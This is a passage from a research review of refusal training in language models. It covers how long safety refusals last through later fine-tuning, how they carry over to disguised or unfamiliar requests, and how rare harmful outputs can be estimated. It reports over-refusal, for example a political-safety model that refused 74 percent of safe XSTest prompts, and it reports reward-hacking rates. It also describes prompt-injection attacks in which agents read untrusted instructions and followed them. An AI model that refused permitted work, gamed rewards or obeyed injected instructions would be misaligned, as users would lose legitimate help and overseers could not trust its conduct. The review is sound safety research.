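NEST had the lowest rate of harmful responses at both stages for all three models, but after the second stage its models still responded harmfully to most of the requests. On Qwen, NEST did better than fixed refusals only because its harmful rate started lower. The rate then rose by 30 percentage points, compared with 26 for fixed refusals. On both Qwen and Mistral, the rate rose least with ordinary chat responses.

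NEST looks more durable than fixed refusals when measured by the fraction of the safe share that remains after further fine-tuning. Qwen, Mistral and Llama kept 58, 33 and 61 percent of their safe share with NEST, compared with 50, 18 and 35 percent with fixed refusals. The result was similar in a separate test, where training on school maths problems lowered Llama's refusal rate from 67.7 to 34.2 percent with NEST and from 60.6 to 16.2 percent with fixed refusals.

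The DPO results are closer. The baseline was the preference data that came with the prompts.

| Model | Standard preference data | NEST |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.1% → 75.4% | 0.2% → 71.3% |
| Alpaca | 66.3% → 86.8% | 58.1% → 84.4% |
| Vicuna | 7.6% → 48.5% | 3.5% → 45.8% |

The most striking case is Mistral, which went from behaving almost perfectly on this test to giving harmful responses to about three-quarters of the requests, whichever data it had trained on.

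The best evidence that familiar wording helps comes from a comparison of four ways to choose among safe candidates from the same source, Alpaca. Choosing the responses with the lowest per-token probability under Alpaca led to a harmful rate of 65.8 percent after further fine-tuning, while choosing those with the highest led to 58.6 percent. NEST's own rule led to 60.8 percent, no real improvement on the 61.0 percent from choosing among the safe candidates at random. Random choice had also given a slightly lower harmful rate before further fine-tuning. The rates at that earlier stage were between 12 and 15 percent, far below the 58 percent for NEST in the main Alpaca experiment, so these figures are comparable only with one another.

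NEST did not reduce over-refusal. Llama refused 9.6 percent of harmless but sensitive requests with NEST, 9.2 percent with fixed refusals and 8.0 percent with ordinary chat responses. NEST also did worse than fixed refusals on a stricter measure of harm. Responses gave specific, usable harmful details for 5.2 percent of AdvBench requests with NEST and 4.0 percent with fixed refusals. NEST did slightly better under a looser definition of usable detail.

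The DPO version also left out 34.4 percent of prompts for Alpaca, and about 11.5 percent for Mistral and Vicuna, because none of the 50 candidate responses to each prompt was safe enough. A model with a 6 percent chance of giving an acceptable response would produce none in 50 samples less than 5 percent of the time, so most of the missing prompts probably had rates below that. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking more samples or adding checked responses from other sources.

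In all their experiments, the researchers treat familiarity to the original model as a predictor of durability, not a proven cause. The correlation between unfamiliar wording and loss of safety was moderate (0.49 to 0.67) within each combination of model and dataset, but fell to 0.28 when they pooled the results. Among the most familiar responses, greater familiarity brought no proportional benefit. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

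### Learning refusals from a steered copy

A developer can also use on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained (the student) responds to a prompt and a second model (the teacher) computes its own next-token probabilities at each point in the response. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student can therefore learn to refuse from a response that contains no refusal, because the teacher may assign a high probability to "Sorry" where the student wrote "Sure". By contrast, GRPO provides no training signal when every response in a group complies.

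Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, made the teacher from a copy of the student model by adding a refusal direction to its activations at every token. The teacher then refused almost everything, including a question about how to clean a showerhead. To keep the student from doing the same, they trained it only on harmful prompts and compared its probabilities with the teacher's for just 50 tokens.

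They chose these tokens by having the teacher respond to 160 harmless instructions and counting how often steering made each token much more likely. The first position yielded mainly refusal openings such as "Sorry", while later positions added words such as "illegal" and "harmful". When they instead used responses from an unsteered Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most of the selected tokens were line breaks, and training on them raised the attack success rate on one benchmark from 1 to 75 percent.

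At each position in the student's response, the loss is

Σ_{v∈S} π(v) · ln( π(v) / π_T(v) )

where S is the set of 50 tokens, π(v) is the student's probability for token v and π_T(v) is the teacher's. Every term contains the student's own probability, so a token the student almost never considers has little influence. Suppose the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 90 percent. If the student gives it 1 percent, the size of the term is 0.045. If the student gives it one in a million, the term is over 3,000 times smaller. The method can strengthen refusals that a model already gives occasionally, but it has much less to work with when they are practically absent.

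Training used 100 harmful prompts with eight student responses each. The table shows each model's average attack success rate over seven safety benchmarks and the share of 805 ordinary harmless requests it refused.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Harmless requests refused before | Harmless requests refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 2.24% | 3.98% |
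| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 1.37% | 2.73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 2.11% | 2.24% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 1.61% | 1.24% |

The students learned very little of the teacher's over-refusal, whereas the steered copies refused at least 95 percent of the same harmless requests. Refusals nearly doubled on the two Qwen models, though from a low level. Some of those responses may not have been refusals, because the software searched for phrases such as "not recommended", which can also appear in ordinary advice. The harmless requests were mostly everyday ones, so they are a weak test of borderline cases.

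The gains on the Llama models were small, and other methods that used far more data did better there. All four models had already been trained for chat and resisted about 95 percent of attacks or more, so the experiment shows that SafeSteer can reduce the remaining failures, not that it can teach refusal from scratch. Li and colleagues say the method requires a model that can already refuse, which they think rules out models that have only been pre-trained. Some of those models may still qualify, since steering worked well on the base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2. Li and colleagues did not fine-tune the students further to see how long the refusals would last.

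### Outside refusals or the model's own

The main advantage of refusals written by a person or another model is that they can cover any request, including the third of prompts for which Alpaca produced nothing safe in 50 attempts. However, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) notes that responses from outside the model may shift it away from its usual way of responding, while self-generated ones reduce this shift.

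*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares safety training methods on five reasoning models. Before safety training, the models gave harmful responses to 54 percent of harmful requests on average. Training on a larger model's responses reduced this to 41 percent, and training on responses the models wrote themselves when instructed to refuse reduced it to 17 percent. On-policy distillation, with a copy of the model given a similar instruction as the teacher, reduced it to 12 percent.

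Those figures make the self-written responses look somewhat better than they are. The models trained on them refused 10 percent of harmless requests, while those trained on the larger model's responses refused less than 2 percent. The self-written responses may therefore have taught a stricter standard as well as a more familiar style. On-policy distillation reduced average over-refusal to 7 percent, but raised it from 5 to 12 percent on Qwen3-1.7B.

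A self-teacher also can't supply refusals that instructions don't elicit from the model. Fu and colleagues therefore tested instructions by counting how often each turned an unsafe response into a safe one, and those that did so more often produced better teachers. Even a good teacher may lose its influence partway through a response. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that the correction breaks down late in responses that began unsafely, because the teacher has to continue from the student's text.

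The most informative comparison of how well refusals survive later training uses an outside teacher. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of SmolLM2-1.7B with help from SafeLM-1.7B, which had learned to refuse during pre-training. They then fine-tuned every copy on school maths problems and measured the attack success rate before and after.

| Safety training | Before maths training | After maths training |
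|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| SafeLM as teacher, on text that SafeLM wrote | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| SafeLM as teacher, on text that the student wrote | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary safety-trained teacher, on text that the student wrote | 1.8% | 15.8% |

The refusals lasted only when an outside teacher with durable refusals corrected the student's own writing. Training on text from SafeLM worked very well at first, but the gains faded as much as those from ordinary fine-tuning. Training on the student's own text did not help either when the teacher's refusals had come from ordinary safety training. The training loss also differed between the two kinds of text, so the text may not explain the whole difference in results. The benefit was smaller for two larger Llama students, and it disappeared when a fifth or more of the later training data was harmful.

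The training objective, as well as the wording of refusals, affects how long they last. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) changes the objective to favour policies whose safety score stays high as later fine-tuning changes the model.

For requests that a model sometimes refuses, it is reasonable to train on its own refusals or corrected versions of its responses, since familiar wording seems to help and takes little extra work. For requests it almost never refuses, a developer has to bring in refusals from outside, and the evidence favours natural ones written for the request over a fixed sentence. It is still unclear how long those refusals last, because none of these experiments reported durability separately for requests that the starting model almost never refused. A developer could find out by setting those requests aside before training, using one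 kind of refusal for half of them and the other kind for the rest, and testing both halves again after ordinary fine-tuning.

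## Whether refusals carry over to unfamiliar requests

A refusal that survives later training is of limited use if the model gives it only to requests like those in its training data, and there is a strong argument that this will often happen. Pre-training exposes a model to far more subjects, languages and formats than any red-team dataset contains, so the model can learn to write harmful text in areas that refusal training never covers. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call this mismatched generalization, and *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) lists it among the weaknesses that disguised requests exploit. Lian, Pan and colleagues argue more broadly in *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) that alignment creates only local "safety regions" and that harmful knowledge from pre-training remains accessible outside them.

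The argument is right that training on a dataset doesn't guarantee refusals for kinds of requests the dataset lacks. Suppose a dataset contains no requests in Welsh, and two models respond identically to every prompt in it, but only one refuses harmful requests in Welsh. Both have the same training loss, so the data don't favour the model that refuses.

### Why a gap in the data may not become a gap in behaviour

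Training doesn't pick between those two models at random, however. It starts from a particular model, which may already refuse some Welsh requests, and it adjusts parameters that the model uses in every language. Let p(x) be the probability of refusing prompt x, and let s(x) = ln( p(x) / (1 − p(x)) ) be the log-odds of refusing it. A small training step that makes the model more likely to refuse x changes the log-odds for another prompt x′ by about

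Δs(x′) ≈ α · (1 − p(x)) · ⟨∇s(x), ∇s(x′)⟩

where α is the step size. The last factor measures how far the same parameter changes affect refusals on both prompts. If it is zero, training on x does nothing for x′. If it is positive, the refusal carries over to some extent, and if it is negative, training on one prompt makes the model more compliant on the other.

For example, a model might refuse the request for a cruel limerick 2 percent of the time in both English and Welsh. Suppose training in English raises the log-odds of refusing the English request by 8, so the model refuses it 98 percent of the time. If the log-odds in Welsh rise by half as much, the model refuses the Welsh request 53 percent of the time. If they rise by a quarter as much, it refuses 13 percent of the time.

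Refusals can also carry over partially because of a superficial cue, like the word "shoot" in Kim and Kim's photography example. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) cites earlier findings that models rely on shortcuts when the training data don't make the intended rule clear. A model that has learned to refuse requests containing the word "insulting" would still comply with a request for a "brutal" limerick.

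### A game with local refusals

Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Game*, explore what happens if refusals carry over only to nearby prompts. In their game, an evaluator sends attacks in each round, and a trainer fine-tunes the model on them before the next. Every prompt is a point in a space where similar prompts lie close together. The model refuses the prompts in the region

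V_ε(D) = ⋃_{s∈D} B(s, ε)

and no others. Here D is the set of training prompts, and B(s, ε) contains every prompt within a distance ε of prompt s. The miss ratio is the share of a round's attacks that fall outside this region, and the evaluator wins by keeping it above a chosen level for enough rounds. The trainer can also add altered copies of stored prompts, much as a developer might paraphrase or translate them.

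The simplest version uses a circle with a circumference of 1. In the published example, the evaluator has five attacks, spaced a fifth of the circle apart, and sends them in order. The trainer can shift a stored prompt by one or two thirds of the circle. A copy of the first attack, shifted by a third, lands 1/15 away from the nearest attack, at 2/5. If ε is 1/15 or less, no shifted copy reaches another attack, so the trainer has to wait for each attack to arrive, and all five succeed.

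If ε is 0.08, the same copy covers the attack at 2/5 before the evaluator sends it. Under the game's rules, only two attacks then succeed against a trainer who chooses the shifts well, although the paper counts three in its walk-through of the example.

With p attacks and shifts of 1/q of the circle, altered copies start to help beyond what exact matches achieve once ε exceeds

ε* = gcd(p, q) / (pq)

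where gcd is the greatest common divisor. Small differences between p and q can therefore matter a great deal. Suppose ε is tiny, the trainer can shift prompts by sixths, and the evaluator has six attacks. The trainer can cover all six after the first round by adding every shifted copy of the first attack. If the evaluator has seven attacks, the same copies miss all the others, and all seven succeed. In practice, this means that paraphrasing known attacks helps only if the paraphrases land near what attackers will try next.

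Wang and colleagues found some regularity in how rewording changes a model's internal representation of a prompt, although real prompts don't lie on a circle. Across seven models, a simple rescaling and shift accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation on average. Adding a reformulation and removing it also had nearly opposite effects in the first layer. But in the last layer's representation of the final token, every model had at least one pair of changes that fell well short of cancelling out. The game is more useful for showing why the kind of rewording matters than for predicting how many rounds a developer will need.

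### Refusals near and far from 47 prompts

To test how local refusals are, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three open chat models to refuse 47 prompts from WildJailbreak, a large public collection that includes disguised harmful requests. They picked prompts from dense parts of the collection so that each had many close neighbours. In the main runs, they trained on 1,600 examples, about 34 repetitions of each prompt, and changed only a very small set of added parameters.

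They tested the models on 2,999 other prompts and sampled ten responses to each, both before and after training. Another model, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, labelled each response as a refusal, as compliance or as ambiguous, and they left out the ambiguous ones.

A test prompt's distance is how far it lies from the nearest training prompt in the original model's internal representation. The clearest results came from representing each prompt by the main direction shared by its tokens' representations, averaged over the layers. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve that is flat for the closest prompts, changes steadily over the middle distances, and is flat again for the farthest. The last two columns of the table give the levels of the two flat parts.

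| Model | Average refusals before training | Average refusals after training | After training, closest prompts | After training, farthest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9% | 80.8% | 100% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 85.6% | 96% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 73.6% | 87% | 26% |

The size of the drop depends on how distance is measured. When Wang and colleagues measured it using only the final token's representation, the fitted rates fell from 89 to 49 percent for Llama, from 90 to 68 percent for Mistral, and from 80 to 46 percent for Qwen. A third measure, the average over all tokens, gave much weaker evidence of a decline for Mistral.

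Training had not simply damaged the models. Their scores on 200 general-knowledge questions changed by no more than 2 percentage points, and their ability to predict ordinary text changed by less than 5 percent. Each model refused at most one of 30 harmless requests. The last check is weak, because a model that refuses 15 percent of such requests still has about a 5 percent chance of refusing at most one of 30. The requests were also plainly worded, so the check didn't test whether the models had started to refuse anything written in the style of a disguised attack.

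The averages after training look better than they would on a typical sample of WildJailbreak. Wang and colleagues drew only 384 of the test prompts at random. They chose 87 percent for their closeness to candidate training prompts, to have enough nearby cases to study.

The fitted curves also show how often the models refused after training, not how much training changed their refusal rates. Llama refused only 22 percent of the farthest prompts, less than its average of 30 percent before training. Training may have had no effect on those prompts, or it may have raised refusals from an even lower starting rate. Mistral refused 57 percent of the farthest prompts after training, compared with an average of 12 percent before, so its refusals probably did carry over to distant prompts.

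The experiment also does not show that distance itself causes the decline. Prompts far from the training set may also be longer, subtler or about different harms. A researcher could test this by training on prompts from the far region and checking whether the pattern reverses. The evidence is probably weaker than the paper suggests, because its statistical model assumes that all prompts at the same distance are equally likely to be refused. If some are much harder than others, the true uncertainty is larger.

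A smaller comparison in the same paper shows that coverage can't be the whole explanation. The models were trained on the same 47 prompts throughout, but as the number of training examples rose from 200 to 1,600, the gain in average refusal rate rose from 2 to 74 percentage points for Mistral and from 4 to 51 for Llama. Qwen gained at most 2 points with up to 800 examples, but about 45 with 1,600. Repetition alone therefore made a large difference to how often the models refused prompts outside the dataset.

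### Varied attacks and reasoning about the task

If refusals weaken as requests become less like the training data, training on more varied attacks should help. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The agent should ignore the hidden instructions and finish the user's task rather than refuse it, so the results apply to refusals only by analogy.

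In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on standard injection templates and on new attacks from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The new attacks clustered around two templates. The success rate of one family of attacks absent from the training data rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent. They conclude that a model trained on clustered attacks learns narrow rules.

Despite that result, training on clustered attacks made the model safer on average, lowering the attack success rate over five held-out families from 33.3 to 19.6 percent. But two of those families used the same templates that the generated attacks had clustered around, so the average probably overstates how well the training prepared the model for new attacks. The rise on the other family amounts to about 21 of 420 cases, from a single training run.

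He and colleagues then rewarded the attacker for variety. A language model summarised the strategy behind each attack, and a judge scored from 1 to 5 how well a running list of known strategies explained it. The reward was

1 − (score − 1) / 4

so an attack that the list fully explained earned 0 and one that it could not explain earned 1. Comparing strategies in this way avoids treating a reworded attack as a new one.

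One experiment divided the attacker's training into five phases and trained a fresh copy of the model on the attacks from each. When the attacker was not rewarded for variety, an unseen kind of attack succeeded 20 percent of the time against the copy trained on first-phase attacks and 25 percent of the time against the copy trained on last-phase attacks. With the reward, the rate fell from 50 to 20 percent. This trend favours rewarding variety, but the final rate with the reward only matched the first-phase rate without it.

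Their full method gives stronger results, though it changes several things at once. A version trained by reinforcement learning on standard attacks alone let through 26.0 percent of attacks from the held-out families, compared with 4.19 percent for a version trained on the red team's attacks and 2.90 percent for the full method. No version used generated attacks without the variety reward, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of having more and stronger attacks. The 4.19 percent figure is also somewhat doubtful, because that version's attack success rate and task-completion rate under these attacks are both identical to those of a different version elsewhere in the paper.

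Reasoning helped even with supervised fine-tuning. He et al. added examples in which the model checks, before each action, whether that action follows from the user's task. The average attack success rate on held-out families fell from 19.6 to 4.19 percent. The success rate of an attack that repeatedly revises its wording in response to the model fell from 40.0 to 27.5 percent, although there were only 40 cases. A rule about the user's task can apply to an attack unlike any in the training data, since the attacker can change the hidden instructions but not the task.

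But reasoning doesn't guarantee the right action. In some of the remaining failures, the model wrote that an instruction was untrusted and then followed it. In others, it treated information it needed as untrusted and abandoned the user's task.

### When refusals spread too far

Refusal training can also make a model refuse requests well outside the subject of the training data. In *Safety for Whom?*, researchers at Multiverse Computing trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, propaganda and targeted persuasion. They wanted it to keep answering factual questions about politics.

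In one study, Qwen3-8B itself wrote the refusals for about 40,000 generated harmful political prompts. After one attempt per prompt, 19.88 percent had no acceptable refusal. Retrying with progressively stronger instructions reduced this to 0.20 percent. It isn't clear that getting refusals for these difficult prompts made the trained model safer, because the experiments don't establish which way of handling them works best.

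After four passes of training on the data from the repeated attempts, the model refused 84.75 percent of new harmful political prompts, up from 9.47 percent. Its average rate of unsafe responses on three general benchmarks fell from 26.26 to 0.14 percent, although all the harmful prompts in its training were political. But it refused 74 percent of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2 percent. These prompts use alarming words or topics, so the model may have refused everyday requests less often.

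A model that becomes more willing to refuse everything will look safer on a test of harmful requests, even if it has learned nothing about telling them apart from harmless ones. Signal detection theory offers a rough way to separate the two effects. It treats the model as giving each request a suspicion score and refusing when the score exceeds a threshold. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves is

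d = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of harmful requests refused, F is the share of harmless requests refused, and z converts a share into standard deviations. Lowering the threshold raises both H and F but leaves d unchanged.

This calculation counts every safe response to a harmful request as a refusal. The distance is then 2.69 before training and 2.35 afterwards. Lowering the original model's threshold for refusing until it refused 74 percent of XSTest would have reduced unsafe responses to about 0.04 percent, slightly below the 0.14 percent that training achieved. The wide transfer could therefore come entirely from greater caution. The calculation is approximate because a model can give a safe response without refusing, and because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different tests.

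Adding harmless requests to the training data reversed much of the damage, especially when Qwen3-8B wrote the answers. In one version of the experiment, XSTest refusals fell from 15.20 to 5.20 percent when the model's own answers replaced another model's. In a second version, they fell from 25.20 to 4.40 percent. Unsafe responses rose modestly. The model's own answers had also passed an automatic check that the outside answers had not, so who wrote the answers may not fully explain the change.

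Training with boundary pairs corrected false refusals more precisely. Each pair consists of a harmful political request and a harmless one on nearly the same topic, such as a request for manipulative campaign messages and a factual question about the same election. Adding almost 5,000 of the harmless requests to training reduced false refusals on held-out pairs from 32.94 to 4.16 percent. Correct refusals of the harmful requests also fell, from 91.88 to 87.72 percent. Over the 1,539 test pairs, the model made about 443 fewer false refusals and 64 fewer correct ones.

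In this case, the distance between the curves grew from 1.84 to 2.89. If training had only raised the threshold until false refusals fell to 4.16 percent, the model would have refused about 54 percent of the harmful requests instead of 87.72 percent. The pairs seem to have taught it to better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. However, the evidence comes from one topic and mostly one model, and the same process generated both the training and test pairs, though from different source prompts.

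### Training on trick questions

Over-caution is one way to handle unfamiliar requests. Another is to teach a model to look past how a request is presented. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions that contain reasoning traps but are mostly unrelated to safety. One asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the short distance makes walking seem sensible. The researchers suspected that a model that learns to notice the real purpose of such a question would also notice the harmful purpose of a disguised request.

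The researchers made 72,000 training examples from posts on Ruozhiba, a Chinese forum known for absurd questions. They trained models by on-policy distillation, using as the teacher a copy of the model that was given the trap in each question. Some models then received ordinary safety training on 2,500 openly harmful requests and 2,500 sensitive but harmless ones, with no disguised attacks. The table gives averages over three reasoning models. The first three columns show the share of responses that a safety classifier rated unsafe or controversial, and the last shows the refusal rate on XSTest.

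| Training | Strata-Sword | WildJailbreak | SafeDialBench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 80.7% | 61.3% | 4.3% |
| Trick questions | 40.0% | 61.0% | 57.3% | 2.8% |
| Safety data | 30.4% | 74.0% | 55.7% | 6.9% |
| Trick questions, then safety data | 19.7% | 55.7% | 48.7% | 8.5% |

The safety data had only a small effect on WildJailbreak's disguised requests, as mismatched generalization would predict. Training on trick questions had a larger effect and made the models refuse fewer harmless requests, so greater caution can't explain the gain. Models trained on trick questions and then on safety data did refuse slightly more harmless requests than models given safety training alone. But by the same rough calculation as before, that extra caution would have lowered the WildJailbreak rate only from 74.0 to about 70 percent, and the rate fell to 55.7 percent.

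However, the researchers classified 681 of the trick questions as related to safety and never repeated the training without them, which leaves an important gap in the results. They add that other sensitive material may remain in the data. The 681 questions make up less than 1 percent of the total, but *The Evaluation Game* raised average refusal rates by 45 to 74 percentage points with 47 prompts. Those prompts were paired with refusals and repeated many times, so the comparison is loose, but it still shows that a small fraction of relevant data could matter.

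The researchers also did not apply the same distillation method to 72,000 ordinary questions as a control, so the benefit may come partly from the method. They ran each kind of training only once per model.

Their analysis of the models' written reasoning hints at what changed. After safety training, models with and without the trick questions were about equally likely to identify what a disguised request was really asking for, but those trained on the trick questions were 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to stop because of a safety rule before they began planning a harmful answer. A model could therefore understand an unfamiliar request and still fail to act on that understanding, much as He and colleagues' agents did when they recognised an untrusted instruction and followed it anyway.

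Wang, Xu and colleagues also derive a bound on how much a new disguise can change the model's internal representation of a harmful request:

D ≤ ρ · [ (cos α / κ) · √(E / μ) + L · sin α ]

D is the average change in the representation, and ρ is the size of the change in the request's surface features. The angle α ranges from 0°, if all of that surface change lies in directions that also varied in the training data, to 90°, if none of it does. E is the model's error on the training questions, κ measures the variation in the least varied of the covered directions, and μ is a lower bound on how much the underlying tasks varied. L is the model's sensitivity to surface changes in directions that training never covered.

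If ρ and L are both 1 and good training has reduced √(E / μ) / κ to 0.1, a fully covered disguise can change the representation by at most 0.1. At an angle of 30°, where three-quarters of the squared surface change is covered, the limit is already about 0.59, and at 90° it is 1. Even a mostly familiar disguise can therefore leave considerable room for failure. A high limit means only that the training data don't rule out failure, not that the model will fail. The researchers did not measure these quantities in their models, so the bound explains how transfer could work but doesn't confirm that it worked this way.

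Training on trick questions first helped less with SInternal, a more demanding safety method that trains a model on examples of checking whether responses are safe and then uses reinforcement learning. It lowered the average rate of unsafe or controversial responses across three models and three benchmarks from 17.40 to 15.05 percent, though two of the nine results got worse. SInternal alone had already reduced the WildJailbreak rate to about 2 percent on both Qwen3 models, which refused around 4 percent of harmless requests. Poor results on disguised requests after one kind of safety training therefore do not show that a model cannot learn to handle them.

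### Why refusals spread in some experiments but not in others

No experiment here varied the breadth of the data, the strength of training and the distance to the test prompts together, so explanations for the different results are inferences. Training strength may explain part of the difference. The political experiment used about 162,000 training examples over four passes, roughly 100 times as many as the main runs in *The Evaluation Game*, and adjusted many more parameters. Since repeating the same 47 prompts was enough to make refusals much more common on other prompts, far heavier training could plausibly spread refusals to unrelated subjects, including harmless ones.

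Broader training data may help a model gain judgement as well as caution. *Safety for Whom?* cites published results for ThinkSafe, the method it builds on, which trained the same model on many kinds of harmful requests. That model averaged about 5.6 percent unsafe responses across the three general benchmarks and refused 1.2 percent of XSTest. Training on the political data led to fewer unsafe responses but more than 60 times as many false refusals. Training length and other settings also differed, so this comparison can't show that breadth was the cause. It is consistent with the boundary-pair results, where a few thousand well-chosen harmless examples made the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

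A model may also represent subjects as similar when they seem unrelated to a person. For example, it may represent a request for propaganda and a request for a weapon mainly as requests it should refuse. A familiar harmful request in an elaborate disguise could then be farther from the requests the model was trained to refuse than a plain request about a new harm. The political experiment did not measure distances in the model's representation, so it can't show whether refusals carried over to requests that the model represents as very different from those in training.

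The results as a whole suggest that caution carries over more easily than the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer who wants to know whether English refusals work in Welsh therefore needs to test harmless Welsh requests as well as harmful ones. A model that declines to write a cruel Welsh limerick about a colleague but will write a kind one has probably carried over some of that ability, while a model that declines both may be refusing Welsh requests regardless of their content.

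## Estimating harmful behaviour too rare to appear in a test

If a model gives no harmful response to 10,000 test requests, its developer can put a likely upper limit on how common such responses are, but can't rule them out. Several research groups have tried to estimate the probability of behaviour that never appeared in a test, which could help a red team decide where to look next.

### What zero failures establish

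The chance that n independent tests all miss a response with probability p, given earlier as (1 − p)^n, falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After n tests without a failure, the approximate 95 percent upper bound is therefore

p ≤ 3 / n

With 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.03 percent. If the public then sends 100 million similar queries, a model at that bound would give 30,000 harmful responses. The true number could be zero, because the bound is only an upper limit. To lower the bound to one harmful response in 100 million queries, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure.

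Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 50 of the 10,000 requests were in Welsh, the bound for Welsh is 6 percent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before trusting a count of zero. A classifier that misses half the harmful responses would double the bound for the whole test to 0.06 percent.

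### When use differs from the test

The bound holds only for prompts and conditions like those in the test. Suppose 1 percent of public queries are of a kind that the test left out, and the model responds harmfully to a tenth of them. Then 100 million queries would produce 100,000 harmful responses, more than three times what the bound allows. If no prompt is more than w times as common in public use as in the test, the bound becomes 3w/n. For prompts missing from the test, no finite w exists, so zero failures in the test put no limit on the rate of harmful responses to them.

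Developers can reduce this problem by testing on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with earlier models, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. They used the results to predict how often the new model would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. But for GPT-5.4 they predicted 1.7 cases of one kind of reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as intended) per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Over 100 million responses, that would mean 35,200 cases instead of the predicted 1,700.

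The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live product, such as in how software tools behaved, rather than from the prompts. With a perfect copy of the live product, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about a factor of 2.5.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Lowering the bound by testing alone takes many more runs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that need far fewer runs than it would take to see the behaviour once. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal characters or unconnected English words. The models always chose the most probable next token, and the rare event was a model choosing one particular token.

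To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on more than 4 billion inputs of each kind. They picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs, so few that ordinary sampling would almost always have found nothing.

One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a second distribution, q, that makes the event more common. It then corrects for the change by averaging

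1[event] · p(x) / q(x)

where 1[event] is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x under the original and second distributions. Suppose a single input triggers the event and has an original probability of 1 in a million. If q picks that input half the time, about 500 of 1,000 samples trigger the event. Each counts as 2 in a million, so the average comes out correctly at 1 in a million.

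The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and extends it to values beyond those in the sample. The better of two versions splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. For example, a token might appear only when two independent conditions hold, each true of 1 input in 10,000. The real samples would contain six or seven cases of each condition but almost certainly none of both together. The combinations would still give roughly the right probability, 1 in 100 million. If the two conditions tended to occur together, the estimate would be too low.

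Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling, though the simpler version of activation extrapolation only barely. The scores somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer would not have.

Activation extrapolation is still interesting for red teaming because, unlike importance sampling, it doesn't need an example of the failure. Importance sampling misses whatever the search for attacks misses. If q never produces a second kind of input that triggers the event, the estimate leaves that kind out, and nothing in the result shows the omission. Wu and Hilton illustrate the difference with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Nobody could feasibly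 find an input that gives a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to whole responses. The researchers kept the prompt fixed and sampled from a copy of the model they had steered towards harmful responses, then corrected for the steering. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

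They also sampled 10,000 ordinary responses to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always took the most probable token, but gave at least one harmful response to 74.0 percent of them over 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. These figures depend on a very accurate classifier. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe responses, it would flag at least one response to about 63 percent of requests even if every response were safe. Olmo's 17.9 percent is well below that, which suggests that the classifier made fewer such errors, at least on Olmo's responses.

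Even innocent rewording of a query changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor predictor of the probability for another, and a developer needs to know how the probabilities vary across many queries.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues use the most dangerous queries in a small test to predict how dangerous the worst query would be in a much larger sample. They start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it shows the behaviour. A model might refuse two queries in a test even though one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other 1 in a billion.

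Sampling is too slow to measure such small values for thousands of queries. In most experiments, the researchers instead had the model compute the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass. This leaves out every other way of giving the same information, so it understates the risk.

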